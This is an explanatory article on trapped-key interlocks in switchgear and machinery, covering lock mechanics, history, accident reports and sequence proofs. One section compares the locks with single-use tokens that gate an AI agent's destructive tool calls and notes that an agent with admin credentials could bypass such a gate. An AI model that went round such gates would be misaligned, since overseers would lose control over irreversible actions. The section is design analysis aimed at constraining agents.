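# Trapped-key interlocks in switchgear and plant, and single-use tokens for AI agents

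## What a trapped-key interlock is and why the order of switching matters

A trapped-key interlock is a lock on a machine that releases its key only when the machine is locked in a specified position, such as a switch locked open. The same key fits a lock on the next machine in the procedure, so nobody can operate that machine until the first is locked in its safe position and the key is free. Engineers fit these locks mainly to high-voltage switchgear (the breakers and switches that connect and disconnect parts of an electrical network), but also to valves, guarded machinery and railway track. The basic device is entirely mechanical. A single-use software token, which one program issues and another accepts once before it acts, works in much the same way, which raises the question of whether such tokens could restrain AI agents as reliably as keys restrain people at a switchboard.

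### Breakers, isolators and earthing switches

A high-voltage circuit contains several kinds of switch, which are not interchangeable even when they look alike. *Keeping electrical switchgear safe* (2015), the Health and Safety Executive's British guidance for owners of equipment between 1 kV and 33 kV, says that a large, solid-looking switch may have quite limited abilities. A circuit breaker can do the most. It can carry and interrupt ordinary load current and also interrupt the far larger current of a short circuit, because its contacts part in a medium such as oil, vacuum or an insulating gas that puts out the arc between them. An open isolator, or disconnector, leaves a gap wide enough for people to work safely beyond it. According to the guidance, it can open or close a circuit only when the current is negligible or when the voltage across its terminals hardly changes. An earthing switch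 connects an isolated conductor to earth, so that the conductor cannot become live unnoticed.

To work on a piece of equipment, an operator opens the breaker, opens the isolators on either side of it, closes the earthing switch, and only then opens the door. To return the equipment to service, the operator reverses these steps.

If someone opens the isolator first, the load current keeps flowing as an arc through the air between the parting contacts. *Incident Summary #II-140058-2022*, from the provincial regulator Technical Safety BC, describes how this happened at a wood mill in Terrace, British Columbia, on 30 June 2022. The mill had switched off and locked out a 2,200-volt log chipper. The foreman then turned the chipper's contactor (a power-operated switch) back on, in a vault about 75 metres away, while a clean-up worker's padlock was still on the isolator beside the machine. The worker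 removed the padlock and closed the isolator, which started the chipper. The worker panicked and pulled the handle back, and an arc formed between the opening contacts, escaped through a gasket and burned his hand. Technical Safety BC puts the temperature of such arcs at up to 35,000 °F (about 19,400 °C).

The mill had padlocks and a written order for locking and unlocking the switches. The contactor's control power ran through a direct-current switch, which the crew were supposed to lock first and unlock last so that nobody could move the isolator under power. The worker had unlocked it first. Each padlock held one switch in place, but none could prevent a switch from being released before another was in the right position, so the mill relied on the crew to remember the order.

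The danger with an earthing switch is closing it on a conductor that is still live, which connects the supply straight to earth and causes a short circuit. The Health and Safety Executive describes how operators have done this with oil switches that have earthing built in, by failing to check a selector and moving the switch from OFF to EARTH when they meant to move it to ON. Closing the switch need not hurt anyone, since these switches can close onto a fault. Operators were injured when they saw the mistake and instinctively pulled the switch open again, because an oil switch cannot interrupt fault current. Manufacturers now supply handles that an operator has to remove and reinsert before reversing the movement, which gives the circuit's protection time to act and the operator time to think. At the mill, too, the attempt to undo the mistake caused the harm. That seems a good reason to block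 the wrong step rather than rely on somebody to correct it.

Other accident records have too little detail to establish a precise cause. WorkSafe New Zealand reports that a worker was burned on the face in May 2016 when an 11 kV isolating link flashed over during switching. Its investigation found problems in the processes and policies behind the job. In Queensland, the regulator's first inquiries suggest that someone switched an isolator during work on a new transformer's cables, causing a short circuit and an arc, according to ECD Online's *Arc flash incident prompts investigation* (2026).

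National Grid's *Substation Interlocking Schemes* (2018), a specification for equipment connected to the transmission network of England and Wales, requires interlocking schemes to guard against these dangers. A scheme must prevent isolators from making or breaking load current. It must also prevent anyone from closing an earthing switch onto a locally energised circuit, or from energising a closed earthing switch by operating an isolator. The interlocking must work in both directions, so if an earthing switch must be closed before a gate can open, the gate must be secured before the earthing switch can open.

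### Two locks and one key

The smallest useful scheme has a circuit breaker, a door to the equipment behind it, a lock on each, and a single key that fits both. Kirk Key Interlock Company's *Key Interlock Operation* (2019), a manufacturer's white paper, describes how it works. In normal service the breaker is closed and its lock holds the key. The operator opens the breaker and turns the key, which pushes out a bolt that holds the breaker open. The key comes free only after the bolt is out. The operator then uses it to unlock the door. The door's lock holds the key while the door is open, so nobody can use it to reclose the breaker. To restore power, the operator has to shut and lock the door, remove the key and return it to the breaker.

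| Where the key is | Circuit breaker | Door |
|---|---|---|
| In the breaker's lock, turned | Free to open and close | Locked shut |
| In the operator's hand | Locked open | Locked shut |
| In the door's lock, turned | Locked open | Free to open |

A fourth row, with the breaker free to close and the door free to open, would require the key to be in two places at once. The protection depends entirely on this being impossible. The locks do not detect voltage, and they work the same way regardless of who turns the key or why.

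The same arrangement works on two switches. Schneider Electric's *Key Interlock Systems* describes two devices that must never be closed together. The key is free when both are open, and closing either one traps it until that device is locked open again. The same procedure applies to two devices that must never both be open. When a job involves a breaker, an isolator and a door, designers chain such pairs together, using a different key for each link.

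### From railway points to circuit breakers

The idea began on the railways, where James Edward Annett of the London, Brighton and South Coast Railway patented a portable key in 1875 (number 3427 of that year, according to Steamindex's *Railway signalling engineers*). It was typically used for points (the movable rails that send a train onto another track) that were too far from the signal box for the signalman to work directly. The key normally sat in a lock on the lever of the signal protecting those points. Removing it locked the signal at stop, and a railwayman could then carry it down the line, unlock the points, finish the shunting and bring it back. The scheme in the table is the same, with a breaker in place of the signal and a door in place of the points.

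In France the inventor was Paul Bouré, an inspector of the Paris–Lyon–Méditerranée railway. *Commande de sécurité (serrure centrale à clefs S)*, Poupard's (2004) entry in a regional heritage inventory, dates Bouré's patent to 1894. *Our History*, a timeline from Sentric, the group that now owns several of the old interlock makers, puts the invention in 1893. Both may well be right, since a patent often follows the invention by a year. The French locks stayed in use for a long time. Most stations on the single-track line from Andelot to La Cluse received them in the 1910s and 1920s, and according to Poupard only two of those stations had since modernised them.

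Electrical engineers took up the principle soon after the First World War. James Harry Castell filed lock patents in London from 1921 and founded his company in 1922, according to *Castell Locks* in Grace's Guide, a directory of British industrial history. Sentric's *Castell Safety Celebrated 100 years of keeping people safe* links his first systems to London's electrification.

In America, Karl C. Randall of Westinghouse applied for a patent on a key interlock for circuit breakers on 30 June 1921. Sentric credits R. L. Kirk with being the first to use one, in the early 1930s, but Kirk's later patent, *Interlock system* (1939), dates his first application to 4 November 1931, more than ten years after Randall's. Randall's patent, *Circuit breaker* (1926), uses one key for both the breaker's controller and the isolator, because an isolator closed while the breaker is closed might burn out and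 injure the operator. The lock also holds the key while the isolator's handle is halfway between open and closed. The device nevertheless became known by Kirk's name in America, as it did by Castell's in Britain.

### Where the locks are in use now

Substations are still one of the main places where trapped-key interlocks are used. National Grid's specification covers sites at 400, 275, 132 and 66 kV, and it requires mechanical interlocking schemes there to use keys. Sequences that involve only power-operated switchgear need electrical interlocking instead, so trapped keys are mostly used on equipment that people operate by hand. The locks secure doors as well as handles around transformers and fuses. Kirk Key Interlock Company's *Key Interlock Switch Gear Specification Recommendations* (2019) recommends that every door to a fused switch stay shut until the switch is locked open.

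Switchboards with several supplies also need interlocks, because connecting two transformers in parallel can raise the energy of a fault beyond what the switchgear can withstand. The Health and Safety Executive recommends interlocks to prevent this. For a board with three incoming supplies and two couplers that join its sections, Sentric describes a scheme with five locks and three keys. In normal operation, the three incoming switches are closed and hold the keys. To close a coupler, an operator must first open an incoming switch to release its key, so no more than three of the five switches can be closed at once. Hospitals, airports and factories have boards like this.

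Trapped-key interlocks also have many uses outside the electrical trade. Sentric's *Trapped Key Interlocking* lists food mixers and conveyors, which people have to enter for cleaning, and loading bays, where a lorry cannot leave while the bay door is open. Kirk Key Interlock Company's *Examples of Key Interlock Systems* (2019) adds valves, railway spurs where tank cars are loaded, and ladders, presumably to make sure they are put back.

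### The same problem in software

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling software tools. The model only produces text. To use a tool, it writes a tool call, which is a request that names a function and supplies its arguments. An ordinary program runs the function and returns the result to the model, which may then make another call. Some functions only read a file or search an index, but others delete a database or pay an invoice. Unless someone has built in a check, the program will run these too, at whatever point in the task the call arrives.

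Deleting a database may be ruinous if no good copy exists, so the deletion should wait for the backup. A developer can write that order into the agent's instructions, but, as with the mill's lockout procedure, nothing would stop the steps from happening in another order. The alternative is to make the deletion impossible until the backup has succeeded. This can be done with a capability token, an unforgeable piece of data that authorises a particular action on a particular resource when presented. The program that makes the backup (the issuer) would create a token when the backup succeeds, and a check in front of the deletion function (the gate) would accept that token only once.

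How far this deserves comparison with a trapped key depends on four guarantees that the key gives to people working on the equipment:

1. The key proves a state. Kirk Key Interlock Company puts it strongly: whoever has the key knows that the device is locked in a known, safe position. A token would have to show that a usable backup exists, which is more than showing that some program reported one.
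2. The key's absence holds that state. While the key is in the door, the breaker cannot reclose, however long the work takes. Nothing so far in the token scheme prevents someone from deleting the backup a minute after the issuer has vouched for it.
3. The number of keys is fixed. Kirk Key Interlock Company tells owners to remove every surplus key before they operate the equipment, and to destroy the surplus or keep it away from operators. National Grid forbids master keys and does not allow two locks on one site to share a key code by accident. Data is easy to copy, and an issuer can always make another token, so here single use has a good deal of work to do.
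4. There is no other way in. Sentric says that a trapped-key system "cannot be bypassed", which is a seller's claim. National Grid asks for something more modest, that nobody should be able to defeat the interlocking without tools or a purpose-built override, and that the override itself should have a lock. An agent that holds an administrator's password, or can run commands directly on the database server, may not need the deletion function at all.

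## How a lock ties its key to the position of a machine

A trapped-key lock has a cylinder that accepts the key, a sliding bolt, a cam that moves the bolt when the key turns, and a housing that attaches everything to the machine, according to Kirk Key Interlock Company. In a typical lock the bolt is 5/8 inch (16 mm) thick, according to *Trapped Key Interlocks Could Advance Machine Safety*, an article in Industrial Equipment News by a Kirk executive. It normally travels 3/4 inch (19 mm). The machine has a part that works with the bolt. On a switch, this is a piece of metal that rotates with the handle and has a recess in its edge, which lines up with the bolt only when the switch is in a particular position.

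### One turn of the key

Suppose that the recess lines up when the switch is open, and that the switch is now locked open with the key out. Closing the switch and getting the key back takes four steps:

1. The operator puts the key in the cylinder and turns it. The cam pulls the bolt out of the recess, which frees the handle. The cylinder now grips the key, because it releases a key only at the angle where the bolt is fully extended.
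2. The operator closes the switch. The recess rotates away, leaving solid metal in front of the bolt.
3. If the operator tries to turn the key back, the bolt hits the metal and stops. The key cannot reach the angle at which it comes out.
4. To recover the key, the operator has to open the switch again, which brings the recess back into line, and then turn the key to extend the bolt.

A house key, by contrast, usually comes out of the lock whether the door is locked or not, so people who find the key in their pocket on the train still don't know whether they locked the door.

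Between steps 1 and 2 the operator can still turn the key back and take it out, since the switch has not moved. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Safety of Machinery* (2024), which reprints an international specification for trapped-key locks, calls the key "releasable" at this stage and "trapped" only after the switch has moved. Kirk Key Interlock Company calls it trapped from the moment the bolt withdraws. The original specification, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2018), lapsed in December 2024. By then ISO had moved the specification's requirements into an annex of its general standard on interlocks. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024) is the final draft of that standard.

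The cylinder and cam link the key only to the bolt. The recess links the bolt to the switch, so a recess in the wrong place would release the key with the switch in the wrong position, even if the lock were good. The lock and the recess often come from different companies. Maddox's *Guide to Kirk Keys Interlocks on Transformers* (2025), from a transformer supplier, explains that equipment manufacturers usually supply the mounting for the lock but leave the customer to choose the lock and key.

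The connection also has to survive rough treatment. Under the Bureau of Indian Standards specification, a trapped key must resist a pull of 250 newtons, roughly the weight of 25 kg, and designers should allow for somebody using a spanner to get it out. A harder twist may break the key, but the broken key must not shear out in a way that defeats the lock. Where the lock controls an isolating switch, the two must be linked by positive mechanical action, which ISO defines as movement that follows inevitably from the movement of another part, through direct contact or rigid pieces.

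### The marks on a key diagram

Engineers use a few abbreviations to record when each key can be removed. Kirk Key Interlock Company uses L-O, L-C and L-O-C for the position of the machine, and E and W for the position of the bolt.

| Mark | The key comes out when | While the key is out |
|---|---|---|
| L-O (locked open) | The device is locked open | The device cannot close |
| L-C (locked closed) | The device is locked closed | The device cannot open |
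| L-O-C (locked open or closed) | The device is locked in either position | The device cannot move |
| E (extended) | The bolt is extended | The bolt cannot withdraw |
| W (withdrawn) | The bolt is withdrawn | The bolt cannot extend |

Most circuit breakers need only an L-O (locked open) lock, since nobody has a reason to lock them closed. A switch between a breaker and a fuse compartment may need both an L-O lock and an L-C (locked closed) lock. Kirk Key Interlock Company describes a switch whose L-C lock shares its key with the breaker. While that key is trapped in the breaker's lock, the switch stays locked closed, so nobody can open it under load. The operator locks the breaker open, takes its key to the switch, unlocks the switch and opens it, which traps the key. The operator can then extend the bolt of the switch's L-O lock, which releases a different key that opens the fuse compartment.

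An L-O-C lock has a recess on each side of the rotating part, so the same key can be removed in either position. The removed key shows that the switch is locked, but not whether current can flow through it. To know that, people have to look at the handle, unless the designer has fitted separate L-O and L-C locks with different keys.

A W lock releases its key when the bolt is not holding anything. This is useful when locking something too early would be dangerous. For example, a worker carries a personnel key into an enclosure so that nobody can lock the door and restore the power.

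### Why doors need a different lock

A hinged door has no rotating part to block the bolt. If someone fitted an ordinary bolt lock to it, an operator could unlock the door, open it, extend the bolt into empty space and remove the key. That key would then unlock the breaker, and power could be restored to the equipment with the door still open. The Bureau of Indian Standards specification illustrates this as an incorrect use of a bolt lock and labels the last stage a dangerous situation.

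Makers therefore design door locks that respond to the door itself. In Kirk Key Interlock Company's design, the lock meets a separate latch block when the door shuts, and it holds the key until the door has closed fully against the block. Other makers use an actuator, such as a metal tongue on the door that enters the lock as the door closes. Opening the door pulls the tongue out, which traps the key. BXH's *Trapped Key Interlock Systems*, a distributor's catalogue page, lists a version whose actuator arm tolerates 10 mm of misalignment either way, and another with a chain for badly fitting gates.

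The lock still responds only to the actuator, so anyone with a spare actuator can push it into the lock and remove the key while the door is open. ISO lists spare actuators, along with screws, coins and adhesive tape, among the readily available objects people use to defeat interlocks. The Bureau of Indian Standards specification suggests actuators with coded shapes where people have a motive to defeat the interlock, and advises owners to limit access to duplicates on the same site.

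### Keys that wait for energy to run down

Opening a switch cuts the power supply at once, but a heavy fan may keep turning for minutes, and a hydraulic accumulator (a vessel that stores fluid under pressure) can drive a machine even after the pump is switched off. Manufacturers sell units for such equipment that hold the key for longer.

Rockwell Automation's product page *Trapped Key Interlock Switches* describes a timed-delay unit. The operator starts a timer by turning a key that never leaves the unit. When the time is up, current flows through a solenoid, an electromagnet that moves the catch, and the operator can remove one or two other keys for the next step. Releasing the keys takes power, so a failed solenoid should leave them trapped, which delays the work but keeps the door locked. The company also makes a stopped-motion unit with sensors that detect whether the machine's parts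 are still moving.

The Bureau of Indian Standards specification combines such devices on an industrial mixer with four guarded areas. Operators must isolate the motors, drain the hydraulic accumulator, discharge the compressed-air cylinders and pin a floating weight in place. A timer allows time for slower energy to dissipate. No one can take the keys that open the guards until all the resulting keys are in one exchange box.

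A key released by a timer is weaker evidence that a machine has stopped than one released by a motion sensor. The timer shows only that a set period has passed. That period is based on how long the machine took to stop when it was in good condition, so it could be too short if the brake is worn. A motion sensor checks whether the shaft has stopped, but it would not detect that a stationary raised weight could still fall.

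### What possession of the key proves

A person holding the key knows that a particular device is locked in a particular position and will stay there until someone returns the key. This assumes that the lock is correctly fitted and undamaged, and that nobody has a spare key, which a later section discusses.

Kirk Key Interlock Company describes keys as "physical evidence of equipment status", which is reasonable if "status" means position. Its stronger claim, that the position is also safe, depends on the designer's assumption when drawing up the scheme that an open switch would leave the equipment beyond it without power. The lock cannot detect whether that is still true when someone opens the door.

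*Trapped or Captive Key Interlocking Systems (ie. Kirk Key Systems)*, a bulletin from the Technical Safety Authority of Saskatchewan (TSASK), first describes a key that comes out only when the equipment is "in a safe zero-energy state". Its next paragraph warns that these systems "DO NOT guarantee" that the equipment has reached such a state. The warning is right, and the first description overstates what the lock ensures. When the handle is locked, the equipment is safe only if the contacts have actually separated, no other supply can reach the equipment, and nothing inside stores a dangerous amount of energy. Any of these conditions can fail while the lock works perfectly.

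### When the handle is open and the equipment is live

An electrician at a cement plant in Logandale, Nevada, died on 1 July 1999 because a switch was locked in the open position although some of its contacts were still closed. According to *Fatal Electrical Accident*, the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration's investigation report, he had opened and padlocked the switch, which fed a 4,160-volt transformer, several weeks earlier. He had also opened the breaker upstream but had not locked it. With the breaker open, he disconnected the transformer's cables without harm. On 23 June a planned outage tripped all the plant's 4,160-volt breakers, and when the power returned he closed them all, including the one he had opened for this job. A week later he went back to replace the transformer and touched the end of a live cable.

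The switch had large main contacts to carry the load current and smaller blades to interrupt the arc. Pulling the handle down had parted the main contacts, but the smaller blades had stuck. Investigators worked the lever several times, but the blades came out only after someone sprayed them with a cleaner.

An engineer explained the mechanism in EC&M's *Switchgear Malfunction Results in an Electrician's Death*. The electrician's widow had hired him for her lawsuit against the switch's manufacturer. For roughly the first 90 degrees of movement, the handle only compresses a spring. That spring then throws the main contacts open, and their momentum and a second spring pull the smaller blade free. If friction is stronger than the springs, the blade stays where it is even though the handle reaches the end of its travel. He saw the same fault intermittently in two other switches of this type.

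He blamed the design, while the Mine Safety and Health Administration blamed dust and dirt. As a witness for one side, he had some reason to prefer his explanation, but the two are compatible, because dirt stopped the blade and the design let the handle open fully anyway. The padlock was an ordinary one, but a trapped-key lock on the same handle would also have released its key, because its bolt would have engaged the handle mechanism and not the blades. ISO uses the term "direct opening action" for contacts that avoid this problem. They separate as a direct result of moving the control, through parts that do not depend on springs.

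Other switches have failed in similar ways with less harm:

- Energy Institute's *Testing if isolation has been effective* describes fans that started after workers had isolated them, because the breaker's knife switches had fused in the closed position. The control-room operator found this out by trying to start the fans before anyone entered the cage.
- In IMCA's *Equipment starts unexpectedly*, a safety notice from the marine contractors' association, a machine restarted despite a lockout because the linkage inside the breaker's handle had broken. Nobody was in the way.
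- A cam broke in a ski lift's 480-volt main switch during testing, according to Technical Safety BC's *Operating handle on disconnect switch failed to properly operate* (2019), and the handle could no longer switch the system on or off. Staff used the switch every morning, and its design life was 2,000 cycles.

The Bureau of Indian Standards specification requires a trapped-key lock to last at least 200,000 cycles. On a switch like the ski lift's, the lock could keep releasing its key long after the parts behind the handle had worn out.

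The gap is wider when the key works only a control circuit. In what the specification calls power interlocking, the bolt locks the handle of the switch that carries the main current. In control interlocking, removing the key opens a small switch, which signals a contactor elsewhere to disconnect the power. If the contactor's contacts have welded together, the key still comes out, so designers normally add monitoring to check that the contactor has responded. The American workplace rule *Selection and use of work practices* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2022) forbids using control devices such as push buttons and interlocks as the sole means of de-energising a circuit.

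#### A supply that is not on the drawings

Equipment can stay live from another source even when the contacts open properly. EEA's *400V Isolated Supply Found to still be Live* (2017), a notice from New Zealand's electricity engineers, reports a supply that stayed live after workers isolated it. They traced the current to old knife switches feeding the supply from its far end. In Queensland, a cable that workers believed was dead arced while they were putting equipment back into service. Resources Safety & Health Queensland's *Risks due to not following procedures of electrical isolation* (2025) lists inaccurate or outdated wiring diagrams, failure to follow the isolation procedure and failure to test properly as possible causes.

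A key scheme is especially prone to this error because its designer works from the drawings. A supply missing from the drawings gets no lock, so the key sequence looks complete without it and the operator has no warning that a step remains.

#### A charged capacitor

A capacitor stores electric charge and can keep it after every switch has opened. At Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, a worker was attaching a safety earth across a capacitor when it arced and gave him second-degree burns on his fingertips (U.S. Department of Energy, 2018). Nobody had safely discharged it first. A timed-delay lock could give a capacitor's discharge resistor time to drain the charge, but it would release the key on schedule even if the resistor had failed. American rules therefore require workers to discharge capacitors, and to treat them as energised while doing so.

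#### A change made after installation

Field modifications are the hardest of these cases to document. TSASK warns that changes on site, planned or not, may alter the isolation sequence or introduce new hazards, but gives no example. Suppose an electrician adds a heater to a switchgear cubicle to keep out damp, and feeds it from a lighting circuit. The breaker, the door and their key will keep enforcing the original sequence until somebody revises it, and the next person to open the door will find a live terminal that did not exist when the engineer designed the scheme.

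### The test at the equipment

TSASK concludes that procedures must not rely on the keys alone to guarantee isolation, and that workers must treat equipment as energised until they confirm otherwise. It asks owners to check a new key system against the installation as built before they energise it, and to review their electrical drawings, including the history of modifications, at least every four months. It requires workers at the equipment to identify every source of energy and use a method it calls Prove-Test-Prove to verify that each is dead.

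The name refers to checking the tester as well as the circuit. The worker tries the instrument on a source known to be live, tests the equipment, and then tries the instrument on the live source again. Otherwise, a broken tester could make a live circuit appear dead. American rules require these checks on the tester above 600 volts. They also require testing the parts that employees will be exposed to, including for voltage that may be feeding back from elsewhere. If it covers the right conductors, this test can catch a stuck contact, a forgotten supply or a new heater circuit even if the worker didn't suspect one. Other forms of energy need their own checks, since a voltage tester cannot detect hydraulic pressure or a suspended weight.

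A voltage reading can also become outdated. According to EC&M, the Nevada electrician may well have tested for voltage before he disconnected the old transformer. If he did, a correct test would have shown that the cables were dead. But they were dead because the upstream breaker, which had no lock on it, was open, not because the padlocked switch had worked. The expert thought he should have tested again when he resumed work three weeks later. Looking through the switch's window at each set of contacts could also have revealed the stuck blade.

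The handle cannot move while the worker keeps the key, so the key is lasting evidence of the handle's position. Whether the equipment is safe, though, depends on everything beyond the handle. The test gives evidence of safety only where and when the worker makes it, and it does not prevent the voltage from returning. TSASK therefore requires mechanical protection after the test, such as earthing chains on high-voltage conductors or locking pins on hydraulic machinery.

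## Key exchange boxes and sequences of several steps

A single key can link only one machine to one other, and many jobs need more links than that. One breaker may supply a room with three doors, or one door may lead to machinery with several sources of energy. For these jobs engineers use a key exchange box, a set of locks that is not attached to any machine and releases some keys only while others are trapped in it. American manufacturers usually call it a transfer block. The Bureau of Indian Standards specification places it between the locks that isolate the energy and the locks on the doors, although a manufacturer may build the exchange into one of those locks.

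### How the box trades one key for others

A key exchange box contains a sliding bolt, like the lock on a switch, but this bolt holds only keys. According to Kirk Key Interlock Company's *Interlock Instruction Manual* (2020), the bolt moves only when every cylinder has its key in it. In a box with three cylinders, for keys P, Q and R, only P can come out when the bolt is extended, and only Q and R can come out when it is withdrawn.

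1. In normal service the bolt is extended and P is in the lock of a breaker. Q and R cannot leave the box, because P's cylinder is empty and the bolt cannot move.
2. The operator locks the breaker open, brings P to the box and turns it. All three keys are now present, so the bolt withdraws. This holds P and frees Q and R.
3. The operator takes Q and R to two doors. Their cylinders are now empty, so the bolt cannot move and P is trapped.
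4. After the job, the operator brings back Q. The bolt still cannot move, because R is missing. Only when R is back too can the operator extend the bolt and take P to the breaker.

Between steps 2 and 3, the operator can still take P back out. *Model MD Series Type T*, Kirk Key Interlock Company's brochure for one of these boxes, describes P as trapped only once somebody has removed one of the other keys.

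The same mechanism can collect keys as well as hand them out. If P and Q can come out only when the bolt is extended, and R only when it is withdrawn, nobody can remove R until both P and Q are in the box. Designers combine the two arrangements as needed. Sentric Safety Group's *Type Transfer Panel Interlock* describes a larger panel in a weatherproof enclosure for exchanges involving eight or more locks.

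An electrostatic precipitator, which uses high voltage to remove dust from flue gas, needs a box that collects many keys and then releases many others, because it has a separate power supply for each part of the filter and several doors and hatches. In Kirk Key Interlock Company's *Kirk Key Scheme Book*, a collection of standard designs, the crew first locks every breaker open. Each breaker's key then unlocks a switch on the matching power supply, and turning that switch to its earthed position releases another key. The exchange box releases the door keys only when the keys from all the power supplies are in its cylinders, so every door stays locked if the crew has missed one supply.

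The crew doesn't have to remember how many supplies there are, because the box has a cylinder for each one. But the designer has to know about every supply. If one is missing from the drawings, or is added later without its own cylinder, the box can release the door keys whether or not that supply is isolated.

### Keys for the people inside

An open door traps its key, but a worker can be inside a room with the door shut. The personnel key prevents a colleague who thinks the room is empty from locking the door and returning its key to the box.

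In the Bureau of Indian Standards specification, the door lock has two keys. The worker takes the access key from the exchange box and turns it in the door lock. The worker can then turn and remove the personnel key, which releases the door. While the personnel key is out, the access key cannot turn, so nobody can take it back to the box. A colleague can push the door shut but cannot lock it. When the worker comes out, shuts the door and returns the personnel key, the access key can be removed again.

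Kirk Key Interlock Company describes a slightly different lock, in which the personnel key comes free after the door has opened. A worker in a hurry could presumably leave that key in the lock and walk in without it. The Bureau of Indian Standards version prevents this mistake by keeping the door locked until someone removes the key. But the worker could still hang the key by the door instead of carrying it inside.

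Several people can enter on one isolation if the exchange box has a personnel key for each of them. Sentric Safety Group says that power then cannot return while anyone is still inside, but this is true only if everyone who entered took a key. If the box has four keys, a fifth person can follow the others through the open door, and returning the four keys would then be enough to start the machine with the fifth person still inside.

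*Principles for the testing and certification of Trapped key interlocking systems* (2025), from the German certification body ETEM Test, requires the operating instructions to tell the owner to use personal keys, or comparable measures, wherever the risk assessment cannot rule out people becoming trapped inside. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards, a personnel key normally removes the need for an escape release, a device that lets someone inside open a locked door. This makes sense because the door cannot be locked while the key is out.

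Kirk Key Interlock Company's *Lockout Tagout* (2019) describes using personnel keys together with ordinary padlocks and tags. Workers keep the interlock's key and can also put a padlock and tag on the interlock itself. Removing the padlock by mistake would not restore the power, because a worker would still have the key.

### A full sequence from the breaker to the doors

Suppose a breaker and an isolator feed equipment in a room with three doors. An earthing switch connects the equipment's side of the isolator to earth. The scheme has six keys:

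- Key A comes out of the breaker when the breaker is locked open. It also fits the isolator, which cannot open without it.
- Key B comes out of the isolator when the isolator is locked open. The earthing switch cannot close without it.
- Key C comes out of the earthing switch when that switch is locked closed. It fits the exchange box.
- Keys D1, D2 and D3 come out of the exchange box while C is trapped there. Each opens one door.

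The isolator and the earthing switch therefore each have two locks, of the L-O and L-C types described earlier. The table shows where every key is after each step.

| Step | What the operator does | A | B | C | D1, D2, D3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing (normal service) | Breaker | Isolator | Earthing switch | Box |
| 1 | Locks the breaker open and takes A | Hand | Isolator | Earthing switch | Box |
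| 2 | Unlocks the isolator with A and opens it | Isolator | Isolator | Earthing switch | Box |
| 3 | Locks the isolator open and takes B | Isolator | Hand | Earthing switch | Box |
| 4 | Unlocks the earthing switch with B and closes it | Isolator | Earthing switch | Earthing switch | Box |
| 5 | Locks the earthing switch closed and takes C | Isolator | Earthing switch | Hand | Box |
| 6 | Turns C in the box and takes the door keys | Isolator | Earthing switch | Box | Hand |
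| 7 | Unlocks and opens the doors | Isolator | Earthing switch | Box | Doors |

In normal service every key is trapped. At steps 1, 3 and 5 the operator has exactly one key, which fits only the next machine or the one it came from. The operator can therefore get the order right without a list of instructions, although a list would save some walking.

### Why the breaker cannot close while a door is open

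The table shows that the correct procedure works. It doesn't show that every other procedure fails, and an operator might try things in any order. The proof of safety starts at the other end, with an open door, and works back to the breaker:

1. A door is open, so its key is trapped in the door lock.
2. That key is missing from the exchange box, so the box cannot release C.
3. C is missing from the earthing switch, so the earthing switch is locked closed.
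4. The earthing switch is closed, so it cannot release B.
5. B is missing from the isolator, so the isolator is locked open.
6. The isolator is open, so it cannot release A.
7. A is missing from the breaker, so the breaker is locked open.

Every step relies on one of two facts about a single lock: a machine cannot move while a key is missing from its lock, and a key cannot be removed while the machine is in the wrong position. The proof does not depend on how the door came to be open, how long it has been open or how many people have handled the keys since. Steps 4 and 5 also show that nobody can close the isolator onto a closed earthing switch, which is one of the dangers that National Grid requires a scheme to prevent.

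The proof holds only if every lock in the chain works. If a worn exchange box released C while a door was open, an operator could carry the keys back one by one and restore power to an open room, even if every other lock worked. ETEM Test therefore requires the box to still enforce its sequence after a service-life test.

Interlocking also covers only the machines in the chain. A line that enters a substation may become live from its far end, many miles away, where different switches control it. National Grid accepts incomplete interlocking of the earthing switch on such a line if extending the scheme to the far end is not reasonably practicable. The switch must then have a label warning that it "is not fully interlocked".

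### Each key is in exactly one place

The proof repeatedly moves from "the key is here" to "the key is not there". Engineers and mathematicians would call this a conservation rule. For key A it is

*A in the breaker + A in a hand + A in the isolator = 1*,

where each term is 1 if the key is in that place and 0 if it is not. Turning a lock or walking across the yard changes which term is 1, but never the total. A second copy of A would raise the total to 2. One copy could stay in the isolator while the other reclosed the breaker, and step 7 of the proof would fail.

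The rule becomes more useful when one key has two possible uses. Kirk Key Interlock Company describes a scheme for a switchboard with four sections, each with its own incoming breaker. Three couplers can join neighbouring sections so that one supply can feed several. Each incoming breaker releases its key when locked open, and each coupler needs the key from one of the two incoming breakers beside it. The rear doors are in three groups. To open the first group, an operator must put the keys from incoming breakers 1 and 2 into the same exchange box.

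With those doors open, breakers 1 and 2 are locked open. Power might still arrive from section 3 or 4 through a coupler, but there are not enough keys for this:

- The coupler between sections 1 and 2 needs key 1 or key 2, and both are in the box.
- The coupler between sections 2 and 3 needs key 2 or key 3. Key 2 is in the box, so it needs key 3, which means locking breaker 3 open.
- Section 3 could then get power only from section 4. The coupler between them needs key 3 or key 4. Key 3 is already in use, and taking key 4 means locking breaker 4 open, which disconnects the last supply.

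This rule prevents the backfeed without a separate lock, but it also has an inconvenient result. The middle group of doors needs keys 2 and 3, so it cannot be open while the first group is open, even if the whole switchboard is dead. The first and last groups can be open together because they have no key in common.

### Checking a scheme by listing its states

The chain from the breaker to the doors is a small state machine, a system that is always in one of a limited number of conditions and can move between them only in certain ways. Its six devices (the breaker, the isolator, the earthing switch and three doors) can each be open or closed, which gives 2⁶, or 64, combinations, but the keys allow only 11 of them.

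| Breaker | Isolator | Earthing switch | Doors | Number of combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Closed | Open | All shut | 1 |
| Open | Closed | Open | All shut | 1 |
| Open | Open | Open | All shut | 1 |
| Open | Open | Closed | Any open or shut | 8 |

A designer can list every condition the equipment can reach by starting from normal service, writing down each move the keys permit, and repeating this from each new condition until no new ones appear. The scheme is safe if the list contains no forbidden conditions, which here include a closed breaker with an open door, and a closed earthing switch with a closed isolator.

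Listing the combinations also shows the effect of a small change. Suppose the isolator's lock for key A were an L-O-C lock, which releases its key in either position. An operator could then lock the isolator open, take A back to the breaker and close the breaker. The list would grow from 11 combinations to 20. In all nine new combinations the breaker is closed while the isolator is open, and in seven of them at least one door is also open.

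Kirk Key Interlock Company uses this arrangement so that technicians can operate an isolated breaker while they service it. The isolator still cannot move under load, because moving it requires key A and therefore an open breaker. In the example, the change would be harmless if the conductors between the breaker and the isolator were outside the room, but it could kill someone if they were behind one of the doors. The designer can't tell from the list which case applies, but can see from it that this needs to be checked.

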